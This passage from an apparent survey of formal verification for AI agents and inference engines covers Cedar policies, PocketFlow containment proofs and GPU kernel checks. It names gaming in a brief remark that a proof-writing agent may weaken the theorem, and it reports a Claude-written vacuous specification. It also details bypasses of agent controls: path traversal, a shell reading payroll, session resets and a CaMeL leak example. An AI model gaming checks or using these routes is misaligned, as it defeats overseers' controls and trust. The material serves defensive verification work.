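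An engine that refused every request would satisfy all four decision properties. The model itself rules out such an engine, as anyone can confirm by comparing the few lines of Lean in its central step with the formula above. The model is therefore the main specification, and the theorems help check that it makes sense.

Most of the work went into the validator, which accounts for 4,686 of the 5,714 lines of proof. While proving termination, the team discovered that the validator could run forever on certain inputs, a bug that tests would have been very unlikely to reveal. They found three more bugs while trying to prove that the validator was sound.

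The team decided against compiling the Lean model for use in production because few programmers know Lean, the language lacks many libraries, and engineers would have had to debug generated C code. A bug in Lean's compiler could also have introduced memory errors. Tools that verify Rust directly, such as Kani, could not yet handle enough of the language and its standard library.

### Comparing the model with the Rust code

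Every day, a fuzzer generates policies, data and requests and gives them to both the Lean model and the Rust code. This is differential testing, the method that exposed CompCert's bugs. Each test runs for six hours, and most process millions of inputs.

Good inputs are hard to generate because a purely random policy refers to attributes that don't exist, so it tests little except error handling. The generator therefore creates a schema first, then data that fits the schema, and then policies and requests that use the data. Even so, 35.5% of the conditions in a typical run were just "true" or "false". The team added another generator, which reduced the share to 9.7%.

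Where there is no Lean model, as with the parser, the team tests properties of the Rust code directly. For instance, printing a policy and parsing the result should give back the same policy. By the time of the 2024 paper, the methods had found these bugs:

| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever |
| Comparing Rust with the model | 10 | The Rust code accepted octal numbers in internet addresses |
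| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | Printing certain policies crashed |

Some disagreements came from mistakes in the model, which rejected "::", a valid internet address. Another arose because the two programs measured text length differently. The team removed the text-length feature because it confused users.

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. The most worrying was in the Rust code for `in`, the operator that checks whether "invoices" lies inside "shared". The generators never produced an input that triggered the bug. Other bugs involved malformed policies, which the generators don't create, or functions that no test called.

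Nobody has proved that the Rust code agrees with the model on inputs that the fuzzer hasn't tried. If the programs disagree on a share *p* of the generator's inputs, the chance that *N* independent inputs all agree is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*N*. Ten million agreements would therefore suggest that *p* is below about 3 in 10 million. But *p* describes the generator's inputs. An attacker who can steer an agent doesn't choose tool calls at random, and needs only one input that makes the Rust code wrongly allow a request.

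### Comparing two policies over every request

Cedar has no general loops, so a program can translate its policies into logical formulas. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, used this to compare two versions of a policy, *A* and *B*. The solver looks for a request *r* and application data *s* on which they differ:

$$\exists\, r, s:\; \text{allow}_A(r,s) \neq \text{allow}_B(r,s)$$

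If it proves that there are none, the policies are equivalent. On three example applications, translation and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives an example from a photo-sharing application. Users may view photos they own, as well as any image file that isn't private. If *o* means that the user owns the photo, *i* that it is an image file and *v* that it is private, the rule is

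$$o \vee (i \wedge \neg v)$$

A developer splits this into separate rules that permit owners, permit image files and forbid access to private photos. Because forbid takes precedence, the result is

$$(o \vee i) \wedge \neg v$$

The versions differ when *o* and *v* are both true, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. The solver finds this difference and confirms that the policies are equivalent once the developer moves the privacy condition into the rule for image files.

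Groups make the translation harder. Two teams cannot belong to each other, but the solver may return such a loop as a counterexample if the formula doesn't rule it out. If the formula rules out loops for all possible teams, the solver may never reach an answer. Cedar's translation rules them out only for the finite set of teams and other objects that the policies can reach. Cutler and colleagues proved by hand that this is enough to avoid both missed differences and false alarms.

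In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proved in Lean that the translation is correct for the full language and that every counterexample the solver finds can be turned into a valid request with valid data. The proofs took 505 hours. She then built and verified five kinds of analysis in one working day, including tests for equivalence and for policies that deny everything. A demonstration tool based on these analyses found possible mistakes in three of eight example applications.

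These results assume that the solver is correct and that the data is well-formed, with no references to users or folders that don't exist. AWS's analysis service runs a Rust version that its developers test daily against the Lean one. The proof covers the Lean version of Cedar, and only tests connect that to the Rust engine. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* therefore overstates the guarantee when it says that the results "exactly match how your policies will behave in production".

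A solver also can't check whether the application's data is accurate. If nobody marks "payroll" as confidential, the analysis of the two rules above remains correct, but the agent can read the salaries.

### Cedar in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore, AWS's service for hosting agents, has a gateway between the agent and its tools, which AWS describes in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Once a customer attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks every tool call that the policies don't permit. Each tool becomes a Cedar action, and the policies can set conditions on the call's arguments. When the gateway lists the available tools for the agent, it omits any that the policies would always deny.

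AWS treats the language model as untrusted, so its design assumes nothing about which tool calls the model will produce. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* promises consistent, deterministic enforcement for every action that passes through the gateway. An agent with a password for the payroll system and a direct network connection to it could bypass the gateway. Customers can also run policies in a log-only mode, which blocks nothing. In any agent system, it must also be verified separately that the code carrying out the agent's actions respects a denial.

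Policies often depend on arguments that the model supplies. In one of AWS's examples, a rule forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but the date comes from the tool call. A model under an attacker's influence could enter a more recent date. The rule works only if something else, such as the refund tool, checks the date against the order. A limit on the refund amount is safer if the tool pays exactly the amount in the call. Facts from the user's login token, such as a customer's status, are safer still because the model can't change them.

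### A correct checker with the wrong rule

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a small example of a wrong rule. The stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the policy permits a refund only when

```
context.input.amount < 500
```

A correct engine will therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS's automatic checks wouldn't flag this rule, because they look for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contradict each other. If someone wrote a second version with "<=", the solver would immediately find the difference at $500, but it couldn't show which version was intended.

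Policy comparison is more useful when someone changes a rule. In another AWS example, a discount policy excludes limited-edition products, and a developer limits the exclusion to orders above 200 units. This allows more discounts, for instance on a limited-edition order of 73 units, even though the added condition looks stricter. Cedar's analysis reports that the new policy is more permissive.

Some wrong rules go unnoticed because Cedar evaluates each request separately. A $500 limit doesn't stop an agent from making ten refunds of $499. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier tool calls. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a rule meant to cap total transfers at $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can request three transfers of $2,000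 at once, and all three pass because none has finished. If the rule adds up requests instead, Dogwood denies the third.

Rules about past events can express more, but Cedar's analysis tools don't work on them. The history these rules use also covers only one session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count, so an agent that can open sessions freely can get around a limit on the number of calls.

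### From English to logic

AgentCore customers can also write rules in English. A language model translates them into Cedar, the validator checks them against the schema, and the solver looks for suspicious results such as conditions that nothing can satisfy. None of this proves that the translation is right. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against phrases like "allow when A or B and C", which could mean either of these:

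$$(A \vee B) \wedge C \qquad\qquad A \vee (B \wedge C)$$

The two readings differ whenever *A* is true and *C* is false. If *A* is "the user is a manager" and *C* is "the account is active", the second reading lets in managers whose accounts are inactive. Both readings are sensible policies, so the solver won't flag either of them.

*AutoCedar* (2026) measured how often translations go wrong. Its system derives a formal target from the requirements, and the language model then revises its policy until the solver confirms that the policy meets the target. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, the system's policy was equivalent to the correct one 89% of the time, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. In the 22 cases where it was not equivalent, the system's policy gave the wrong answer to at least one possible request.

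Human review may not catch these errors. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which a tool that summarises exactly which requests a policy allows raised reviewers' accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%.

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks apply the same idea to a chatbot's answers. A company uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and the service extracts the rules as logical formulas. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the exchange into logic, and the service checks the answer against the rules. AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the rules (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025).

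That describes the logical step, but not the translations on either side of it. Suppose the handbook grants a benefit only to full-time staff, and an employee writes that she works three days a week. If the translation records her as full-time, the service can reason correctly and still wrongly conclude that she gets the benefit. According to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation*, the service gives each translation a confidence score between 0 and 1, which a proof would not need. AWS also cautions that documents with nested conditions or contradictions may not translate cleanly. AWS's later announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers. An accuracy figure is a more suitable kind of claim for the whole service, although "up to" leaves the typical figure open.

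### CIV-Bench: solvers, tests and judges on clinical rules

A solver can be compared fairly with other methods when the rules are already in a formal language. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (June 2026) made this comparison with CIV-Bench, a benchmark of 832 synthetic clinical rule sets and state machines. The researchers all work for Waymark, which provides free medical and social services to patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes.

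Each item comes with a safety property, such as "never recommend these two drugs together". The state machines describe care over several visits, where for example a patient's documented need for housing must stay open until someone deals with it. In 612 items the rules violate the property, and in 220 they don't. The solver checked the state machines by bounded model checking and then tried to remove the bound by induction. The main results were:

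| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Mean time per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 s |
| 1,000 random tests per item | 569 | 0 | 0.004 s |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 s |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 s |

Random tests found every violation that required at most four simultaneous conditions or four successive visits, but only 36% of those that required twelve, which random inputs rarely trigger. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the items, and their majority verdict caught 16 of 20 violations.

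The researchers had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the language-model judges, but one judge, GPT-5.5, found them all. They argue that the solver still provides better evidence, because it proves that a property holds for every input, whereas a judge's perfect score covers only the items it was tested on. The statistics partly support this, since the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's detection rate extends down to 99.4%. The solver was also about 2,000 times faster.

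The comparison favors the solver in one respect, because it sets the solver against 1,000 random inputs when the items are small enough to test exhaustively. The researchers tested them this way to establish the right answers, using a program that tried every possible input to each rule set and explored the states that each state machine could reach. For items this small, exhaustive testing gives as strong a guarantee as a solver. Solvers become more valuable when there are too many inputs to try, which the benchmark hardly tests.

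The solver's guarantee also depends on the code that runs it and reports its results. A language model wrote the verification code under the researchers' direction, and for a while the verifier reported that a property held when the solver had timed out. The researchers fixed the bug after comparing the verifier's results with known answers, which a hospital with its own rules would not have. IronFleet's build tool had a similar bug.

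They also encoded three published medical guidelines. One calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy if either of two blood-pressure readings is severely high. When the researchers changed the rule's "or" to "and", the solver found a case where a patient with one dangerous reading would go untreated. It caught the error because they had written the safety property separately from the treatment rule. If the safety property had contained the same error, the solver would have proved the faulty rule safe.

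## PocketFlow: proving what an agent framework lets through

When Cedar denies a tool call, the agent's own software still has to enforce the denial. Most agents run on a framework, a program that repeatedly prompts the model for its next action and carries it out. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that a version of PocketFlow, a small framework, follows three rules no matter what the model requests.

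PocketFlow's core is about 100 lines long. An agent built with it is a graph of nodes. Each node does one job, such as reading a file, and then returns a label that determines which node runs next. Larger frameworks such as LangChain contain the same kind of loop, with far more code around it.

### A model that can return anything

The proof uses Dafny. In the Dafny program, the language model is a method without a body, roughly like this:

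```
method GetActionFromModel() returns (action: Action)
```

Since the method has no body, Dafny can assume only that the result has the type Action, so it must prove the rules for every value of that type. The type allows four kinds of action, and details such as file paths can be anything. The proof therefore holds whether the model is sensible, broken or controlled by an attacker. Moon and Varshney compare this to a reactor's control rods, which fall into place by gravity when active control fails.

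The three rules are:

- The agent reads only files inside its workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on a fixed list.
- It takes no more than a fixed number of steps.

The framework keeps a record of the files read, the tools called and the steps taken. In symbols, the record must always satisfy

$$\forall p \in \text{reads}:\ \text{StartsWith}(p, \text{root}) \qquad \forall t \in \text{calls}:\ t \in \text{allowed} \qquad \text{steps} \le \text{max}$$

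The main theorem is about boundary events, which represent the framework's effects on the outside world, because a rule about records would be of little use if the framework could read a file without recording it. When the framework rejects an action, it emits an event that has no effect.

### One forbidden request

Suppose the invoice agent's workspace is `/shared/invoices`, and a malicious invoice causes the model to output a request to read `/private/payroll`. A parser turns the model's text into a value of type Action, in this case a read request with that path. The proof doesn't cover the parser and assumes only that it produces some value of type Action, so if the parser garbles the path, the framework checks the garbled path.

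The verified loop then does something like this:

```
action = GetActionFromModel()
if action is a read request:
    if StartsWith(action.path, root):
        emit Read(action.path)
    else:
        emit NoEffect
```

The payroll path doesn't start with `/shared/invoices`, so the framework emits the event with no effect, and the list of files read doesn't change. In the proof, the path is an unknown value, so Dafny has to verify both branches. If a developer had left out the check, Dafny could not have shown that each newly recorded path starts with the workspace's path, and verification would have failed.

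The model could also generate a request for `/shared/invoices/../../private/payroll`. This path starts with the right text, but each `..` moves up one folder, so it leads to the payroll. If StartsWith compares plain text, as its name suggests, the request passes the check and the agent can read the payroll even though the theorem holds. Other code would have to resolve the dots before the comparison and also handle symbolic links, which are files inside the workspace that point to files elsewhere. Moon and Varshney call this kind of failure a property-completeness gap, meaning that the formal policy doesn't capture the intended one.

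### From one step to a whole run

To extend the result to runs of any length, the proof uses two descriptions of the framework. The abstract one contains little more than the records and the rules. The concrete one follows the actual loop, including its history of steps and whether it has halted.

By the soundness theorem, if the abstract description obeys its policy for every possible sequence of actions, and every concrete step matches an abstract one, then the concrete description obeys its policy at every step, no matter what chooses the actions.

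Matching has a precise meaning. Let *s* be the state before a step, *a* the action, *e* the event and *s*′ the state afterwards, with *M* marking the abstract description and *I* the concrete one. The two starting states must match. From any pair of matching states, each concrete step must then have an abstract counterpart with the same action:

$$s_I \xrightarrow{\;a,\;e_I\;} s_I' \quad\Rightarrow\quad \exists\, e_M, s_M':\;\; s_M \xrightarrow{\;a,\;e_M\;} s_M'$$

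The two events must match, and so must the two new states. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the concrete step must obey the concrete policy.

In any run of the concrete framework, with actions *a*₀, *a*₁ and so on, the two descriptions start in matching states. Suppose they still match after *i* steps, and the model returns *a*ᵢ. Whatever step the concrete framework then takes, the matching condition guarantees an abstract step with the same action that ends in a matching state, so the descriptions also match after *i* + 1 steps. If *a*ᵢ is the payroll request, neither step has any effect.

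Repeating this produces an abstract run with the same sequence of actions as the concrete run. The abstract policy holds for all sequences of actions, including this one, so by the last condition it also holds for the concrete run. The argument does not depend on how the model chose the actions.

The abstract description must also be proved to obey its policy, but this is easy. For example, the step counter starts at zero, and the framework adds one only while the counter is below the limit, so the counter can never exceed the limit.

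Every concrete step needs an abstract counterpart, but the concrete framework doesn't have to do everything the abstract description permits. A framework that rejected every request would therefore satisfy the theorem.

Dafny checks the whole proof and then translates the verified program into Python. The guarantee applies to this generated Python, so a team that installs the ordinary PocketFlow package doesn't get it. The guarantee also depends on Dafny's verifier and compiler being correct. The proof follows the pattern of IronFleet, the earlier Dafny project whose build tool could report any program as verified.

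### Claude behind a barrier

Two Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did most of the work in an automated sequence of seven phases. Sonnet explored the code, and Opus wrote the specification and the proofs, starting from a fixed template.

The phase that derives the safety property receives only the framework's interface and the template, to keep Claude from simply describing the code in its specification. A later phase receives the code but can't change the property.

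Moon and Varshney express this in information-theoretic terms: given the interface, the template and the model's weights, the property contains no information about the code. The condition on the weights matters because PocketFlow has been public since 2024, so Claude may have seen the code in training even though the barrier keeps it out of the prompt.

Each specification then has to pass three checks before the final verification:

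- **Resolution:** Dafny can read the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity:** verification fails after the pipeline removes almost everything from the proof's main invariant and empties the proofs of its lemmas.
- **Discrimination:** verification fails after a language model plants a plausible mistake in the proof file.

The evaluation ran the pipeline on only two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions, each with and without the barrier. All four runs passed the three checks and the final verification. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Removing the barrier raised token use by 25 to 56% because the model then also had to read the code.

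The barrier made little difference for the file-reading workflow. Without it, the specification contained a few traces of the code, such as comments citing line numbers, but still restricted what the agent could do.

### A rule about an empty list

The document workflow exposed a weakness in the checks. The workflow may retrieve only documents on an approved list, but the template has no field for documents, only for files, tool calls and steps.

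Behind the barrier, Claude recorded each retrieved document as if it were a tool call. The rule "every tool call is on the list" therefore meant that every retrieved document was on the list. This is the right property, although the rule calls the documents tool calls.

Without the barrier, Claude could see that documents weren't tool calls, and it left the list of tool calls empty throughout. An empty list contains no unapproved tools, so the rule was true in every state and restricted nothing. This workflow reads no files, so the list of file reads also stayed empty. Of the three rules, only the step limit still had any effect.

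This specification passed all three checks. The vacuity check showed that the proof as a whole needed its invariant, but the other parts of the theorem alone were enough to make verification fail. The planted mistake was in the proof file, not in the workflow's handling of documents. Planting a bug in the workflow, by removing its document check, would have exposed the problem.

Moon and Varshney report the failure themselves and propose an additional check that each rule applies to something in at least one reachable state. They also suggest writing a new template for each workflow. In the barrier run, Claude happened to find a suitable field for the documents, but a workflow with a more unusual effect might not have one.

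### How universal is the guarantee?

Moon and Varshney call their guarantee universal because it covers every value of the action type. They rank it above alignment training, which they think can at best support claims about a given distribution of inputs, and above red teaming and sandboxing, whose evidence they consider empirical. The comparison is somewhat unfair to sandboxes, since AWS has bounded proofs for parts of Firecracker.

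"Universal" applies to actions that pass through the framework. Extending the guarantee to a deployed agent requires effect exclusivity, the assumption that every effect the agent can have on the outside world goes through the verified interface. The theorem doesn't cover a Python library that opens its own network connection, or an operating system bug that lets the agent's process read other files. Moon and Varshney accept this and recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly a decade, as an example of what can go wrong with sandboxes. A verified framework running on the same kernel would also be exposed to that flaw.

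An ordinary tool can break the assumption as well. Suppose the approved list includes a shell, which runs any command it receives. The model asks for the shell with the command

```
cat /private/payroll
```

and the framework allows the call because the shell is on the list. The shell then reads the file itself, so the framework never sees a read request. All three rules hold, but the workspace restriction has become worthless. Moon and Varshney say plainly that with a general shell the guarantee "collapses". Their answer is that developers should offer the agent a few narrow actions instead. That is good advice for an invoice agent, but coding agents get much of their usefulness from the shell.

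The tool rule has a similar gap even without a shell, because it checks which tool the model calls but not the arguments the model passes. If the list of allowed tools includes email, the model can email the invoices to anyone. The three rules don't prevent this, but the method can, because a policy can also refer to an action's arguments. A developer could add a list of approved recipients and prove that the framework enforces it.

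An agent that reads only permitted invoices can still report the wrong total or lie about what it found. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their guarantee because a rule about actions and states can't refer to the meaning of a text. They leave these to methods that work on the model's outputs.

Moon and Varshney also argue that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which doesn't depend on the model's ability, but less clearly true of a deployed agent, because a more capable model is more likely to find a way around the interface. Claude has already found hundreds of bugs in heavily fuzzed C libraries. They reply that the gaps a model could exploit are in ordinary code, which engineers can inspect and repair, whereas nobody can verify a model's intentions. That is a strong reason to prefer assumptions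 about code to assumptions about intentions, though engineers still have to find the gaps before the model does.

### Sixteen fixes to the Claude Agent SDK

It took only a couple of short prompts to get 16 sets of fixes from Boris Cherny's formalisation of the Claude Agent SDK. Unlike the PocketFlow proof, these fixes improved a toolkit that people already use in production.

Dafny generates the verified PocketFlow program from the text it has checked, whereas the SDK proofs are about Claude's own description of the code. Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a description might, for example, assume that a callback (a function the toolkit calls when something happens) never calls the toolkit again. If the real callback does, the program can fail even though the proof is valid.

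In one cited case, researchers asked Claude for a TLA+ model of how etcd, a database for configuration data, implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It had little to do with etcd's code, but it passed every check because it was a good model of Raft. In a model of another system, ZooKeeper, old votes accumulated in a set, whereas the real program overwrites them.

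The property being proved can also be wrong. An agent rewarded for finishing a proof has an incentive to weaken the theorem instead of reporting a bug. To connect a model to its program, Tolmach and Klaus want a translation that follows a formal definition of the programming language, or at least differential testing of the model against the program.

Some properties are hard to state in TLA+. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains that a TLA+ property must hold for each individual run of a system. You can state that an agent never deletes a file without approval, but you can't directly state that the user can stop the agent from any state, because that is a claim about what is possible. You also can't directly compare two runs, for instance to show that they look the same to an outsider when only a secret differs. Wayne describes workarounds for some of these cases, such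 as adding a history of past states to the model.

Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) shows how much more work it takes to tie an AI-written model to production code. The company, which sells software testing, had Claude Fable 5.2 write TLA+ models of two Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp. It then used trace validation, which checks whether recorded runs of the real libraries are possible in the models. Its engineers repaired bugs and refined the models until the safety proofs succeeded and every test run conformed. The proofs cover the designs in the models, with the fixes included, and the evidence that the models match the code is only as good as the test runs. The SDK run, as Cherny reported it, did not include trace validation.

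### Checking policies, actions and data

Other systems also check what agents do, but they either prove different things or prove nothing. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns an English request into a policy function, and a verifier proves that the function meets conditions that a language model also wrote. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules, such as asking for confirmation before a transfer to anyone outside the family, and tests how well the rules prevent harm. CaMeL labels data by its source and refuses to pass it to sensitive tools when the labels forbid it.

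At run time, VeriGuard uses another language-model component to extract the arguments for its policy function from the agent's data. If that component extracts the wrong user role, even a correct policy function can reach the wrong decision.

CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found a leak in it. A simplified version of their example tries to tell an attacker whether a bank balance is high:

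```
tmp = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. When the balance is high, the program changes *tmp*, so CaMeL marks *tmp* as secret. The program then skips the next branch and never changes *rich*, so *rich* keeps its public label and CaMeL lets the email through. When the balance is low, *rich* becomes false and no email goes out, so the attacker learns the secret from whether the email arrives.

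To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and used Lean to prove that it has a property called noninterference. This means, roughly, that changing a secret doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider can observe, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run. The proof applies directly to the interpreter that calls the model. On a banking benchmark, an agent written in this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

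Several systems from later in 2026 put a Lean-verified policy between the model and its tools. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), unprotected agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, while protected agents made none, as the proof predicts. The more informative result is that the share of completed tasks did not change significantly when the agents received feedback on rejected calls. *Tether* (2026) proves that a policy preserves seven safety properties over action sequences of any length. *Agenra* (2026) runs its proved core on live calls and lists the unproved parts it relies on, including the Python code that carries the calls and the behaviour of the tools. It can confirm that a reviewer approved an action but cannot check whether the approval was correct.

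By contrast, *Lean4Agent* (2026) assumes that the language model performs each step of a workflow correctly, and proves that the steps fit together. The proof can therefore cover the task itself, such as whether a summary step receives what it needs from a search step, which a rule about permitted actions can't do. But the assumption fails if the model gets even one step wrong.

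## Compilers and GPU kernels that run the model

The PocketFlow proof allows any model output, so it holds even if the code that runs the model is broken. Users would still notice, because the answers depend on the inference engine doing the network's arithmetic correctly. Some Claude users got worse answers than usual in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the problem to three separate bugs.

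The first bug sent some requests for Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The second bug was a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that made no sense, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. The third was a compiler fault.

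### How the most likely token disappeared

The engine picks each next token (a fragment of text) at random, according to the model's probabilities. To avoid nonsense, Anthropic's engine considers only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to total, say, 0.99. It found them using approximate top-k, which is fast but may make mistakes about the least likely candidates.

In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format, but the compiler, XLA, converted some operations to 32 bits because the chip runs 32-bit operations faster. Two operations could then produce different results for which token was most probable.

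For example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.4005, which rounds to about 0.4004 in bf16. One operation finds the maximum in 32 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose 16-bit probability is at least that high. The second operation drops the top token because 0.4004 is less than 0.4005.

Engineers added a workaround for a precision problem. In late August 2025 they deployed code that fixed the problem, and they removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a different fault, in which approximate top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results.

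The fault occurred only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). XLA needs to know its array sizes in advance to optimise heavily (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, 2025), so a new batch size can lead to different machine code. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

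Anthropic's evaluations didn't reveal the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Suppose Claude normally gets 80% of benchmark questions right, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If this happens to 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.16 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points. The drop would be twice the size of this noise with roughly 250,000 questions.

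### Proving that two programs compute the same thing

Most of an engine's work happens in GPU kernels, small programs that thousands of threads run at once. (They are unrelated to operating-system kernels and to Lean's kernel.) Engineers, compilers and language models keep rewriting the same few dozen operations to make them faster. The specification is therefore easy to find: the new version must give the same result as a slow version that people already trust. In symbols,

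$$\forall \ell\;\forall x:\; A(x)[\ell] = B(x)[\ell]$$

where *A* and *B* are the two programs, *x* is the input and *ℓ* is a position in the output.

Driscoll and colleagues built a tool, Volta, that checks this by running both kernels on symbols instead of numbers. Each output position then holds a formula. One of their examples is softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. For two scores, the simple version computes the left-hand side below. FlashAttention, a fast method for a central step in language models, in effect computes the right-hand side, where *M* is the larger score:

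$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}} \;=\; \frac{e^{x_1-M}}{e^{x_1-M}+e^{x_2-M}}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the right-hand fraction by *e*^*M* gives the left-hand one, so the two agree for all scores. Volta does this kind of algebra automatically.

Threads run in no fixed order, so Volta also looks for data races, in which one thread reads or writes a memory cell while another is changing it. If there are none, Volta needs to try only one order, because the researchers proved that every other order then leads to the same formulas. They used the proof assistant Agda to check the key step.

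Volta works only for fixed tensor shapes. A tensor is an array of numbers, and its shape is its length along each dimension. Once the shape is fixed, Volta can run every loop to its end and work out every memory address. The result covers all possible values in a tensor of that shape, but doesn't extend to a tensor with even one more row. Volta also compares only the first block of threads in each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way.

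Within these limits, Volta is quick. It took about 46 seconds to verify a convolution kernel that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds. The optimised kernel ran 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software for neural networks.

### Rewrites that hold for every size

A compiler like XLA represents the network's computation as a graph of operations and replaces inefficient parts with more efficient ones before it generates machine code. The replacement rules are meant for tensors of any shape, so checking them at one shape isn't enough.

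*TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that holds for lists but not for grids. One side of the rule keeps the first half of the entries in each direction, and the other keeps every second entry. Both sides then set an entry to zero if its position, counted from 0, is at least 1 in every direction.

For the list (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*, *f*), the first side keeps (*a*, *b*, *c*) and the second keeps (*a*, *c*, *e*). After the zeroing step, both are (*a*, 0, 0). For a grid with four rows and four columns, only the bottom-right entry of each result becomes zero, and the results differ:

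$$\begin{pmatrix} y_{00} & y_{01}\\ y_{10} & 0\end{pmatrix} \;\neq\; \begin{pmatrix} y_{00} & y_{02}\\ y_{20} & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

TensorRight proves rules for tensors of every shape. Its solver treats the length of each dimension as an unknown whole number, so a single proof covers all lengths. The number of dimensions is harder to handle because the formula itself changes with it. The researchers showed that each rule has a number *k* such that, if the rule holds for every number of dimensions up to *k*, it holds for any number. TensorRight calculates *k* and checks the cases up to it, so a finite set of checks proves the rule for every shape.

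TensorRight proved 115 of 175 rules from XLA's algebraic simplifier, most in under a second each. The best earlier automatic tool in the comparison proved 16, and only for fixed shapes. TensorRight also helped to generalise a rule about padding in convolutions. XLA's developers had restricted that rule to easy cases and noted in a code comment that they had chosen not to think through the harder ones.

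The proofs cover the rules as the researchers wrote them in TensorRight's language. They don't cover the C++ code that applies the rules in XLA or the later stages that produce TPU instructions.

### Kernels that pass their tests

Developers normally use differential testing to compare a new kernel with a trusted version on random inputs, and accept small differences due to rounding. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) used their tool, Dirigo, to examine 6,988 AI-written programs that had passed such tests, and found that 600 were faulty.

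One program is meant to add 64 partial sums, but its loop stops one step early and leaves out half of them. On random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum are strongly negative. The next step applies GELU, a function that maps strongly negative numbers to almost zero, so the error nearly disappears. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the faulty and correct programs never differed by more than 0.0005, and the test accepts differences of up to 0.01. An input with larger values would expose the fault.

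Dirigo picks one output position and uses a solver to look for an input that makes the two programs differ there. Of the 226 faults Dirigo found this way, 218 showed up at the first position it tried. Proving a program correct, however, requires checking every position, which Dirigo did for 1,646 programs. The researchers estimate that this would take up to seven years for some others. Dirigo could not handle another 1,872 programs because they broke its assumptions or used unsupported instructions.

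Human-written kernels have similar problems. Vu and Tan (2026), in *RACER*, checked 2,408 kernels from 41 open-source projects, including libraries that serve language models. Their tool proved 1,698 equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no sign of a bug in the others it tried. It refused to run 499. The work uncovered 82 bugs, of which 76 were new:

| Why tests miss the bug | Bugs | Example |
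|---|---|---|
| It needs a special input value | 7 | A function treats an input exactly equal to its threshold wrongly |
| It depends on something tests don't vary | 11 | A sum starts from whatever the memory cell already held |
| It affects memory outside the output | 6 | A kernel writes 4,096 values into space for 64 |
| The error is smaller than the tolerance | 6 | A formula adds a small constant instead of subtracting it |
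| Other reasons, such as untested code | 52 | A kernel pairs the wrong elements of a vector |

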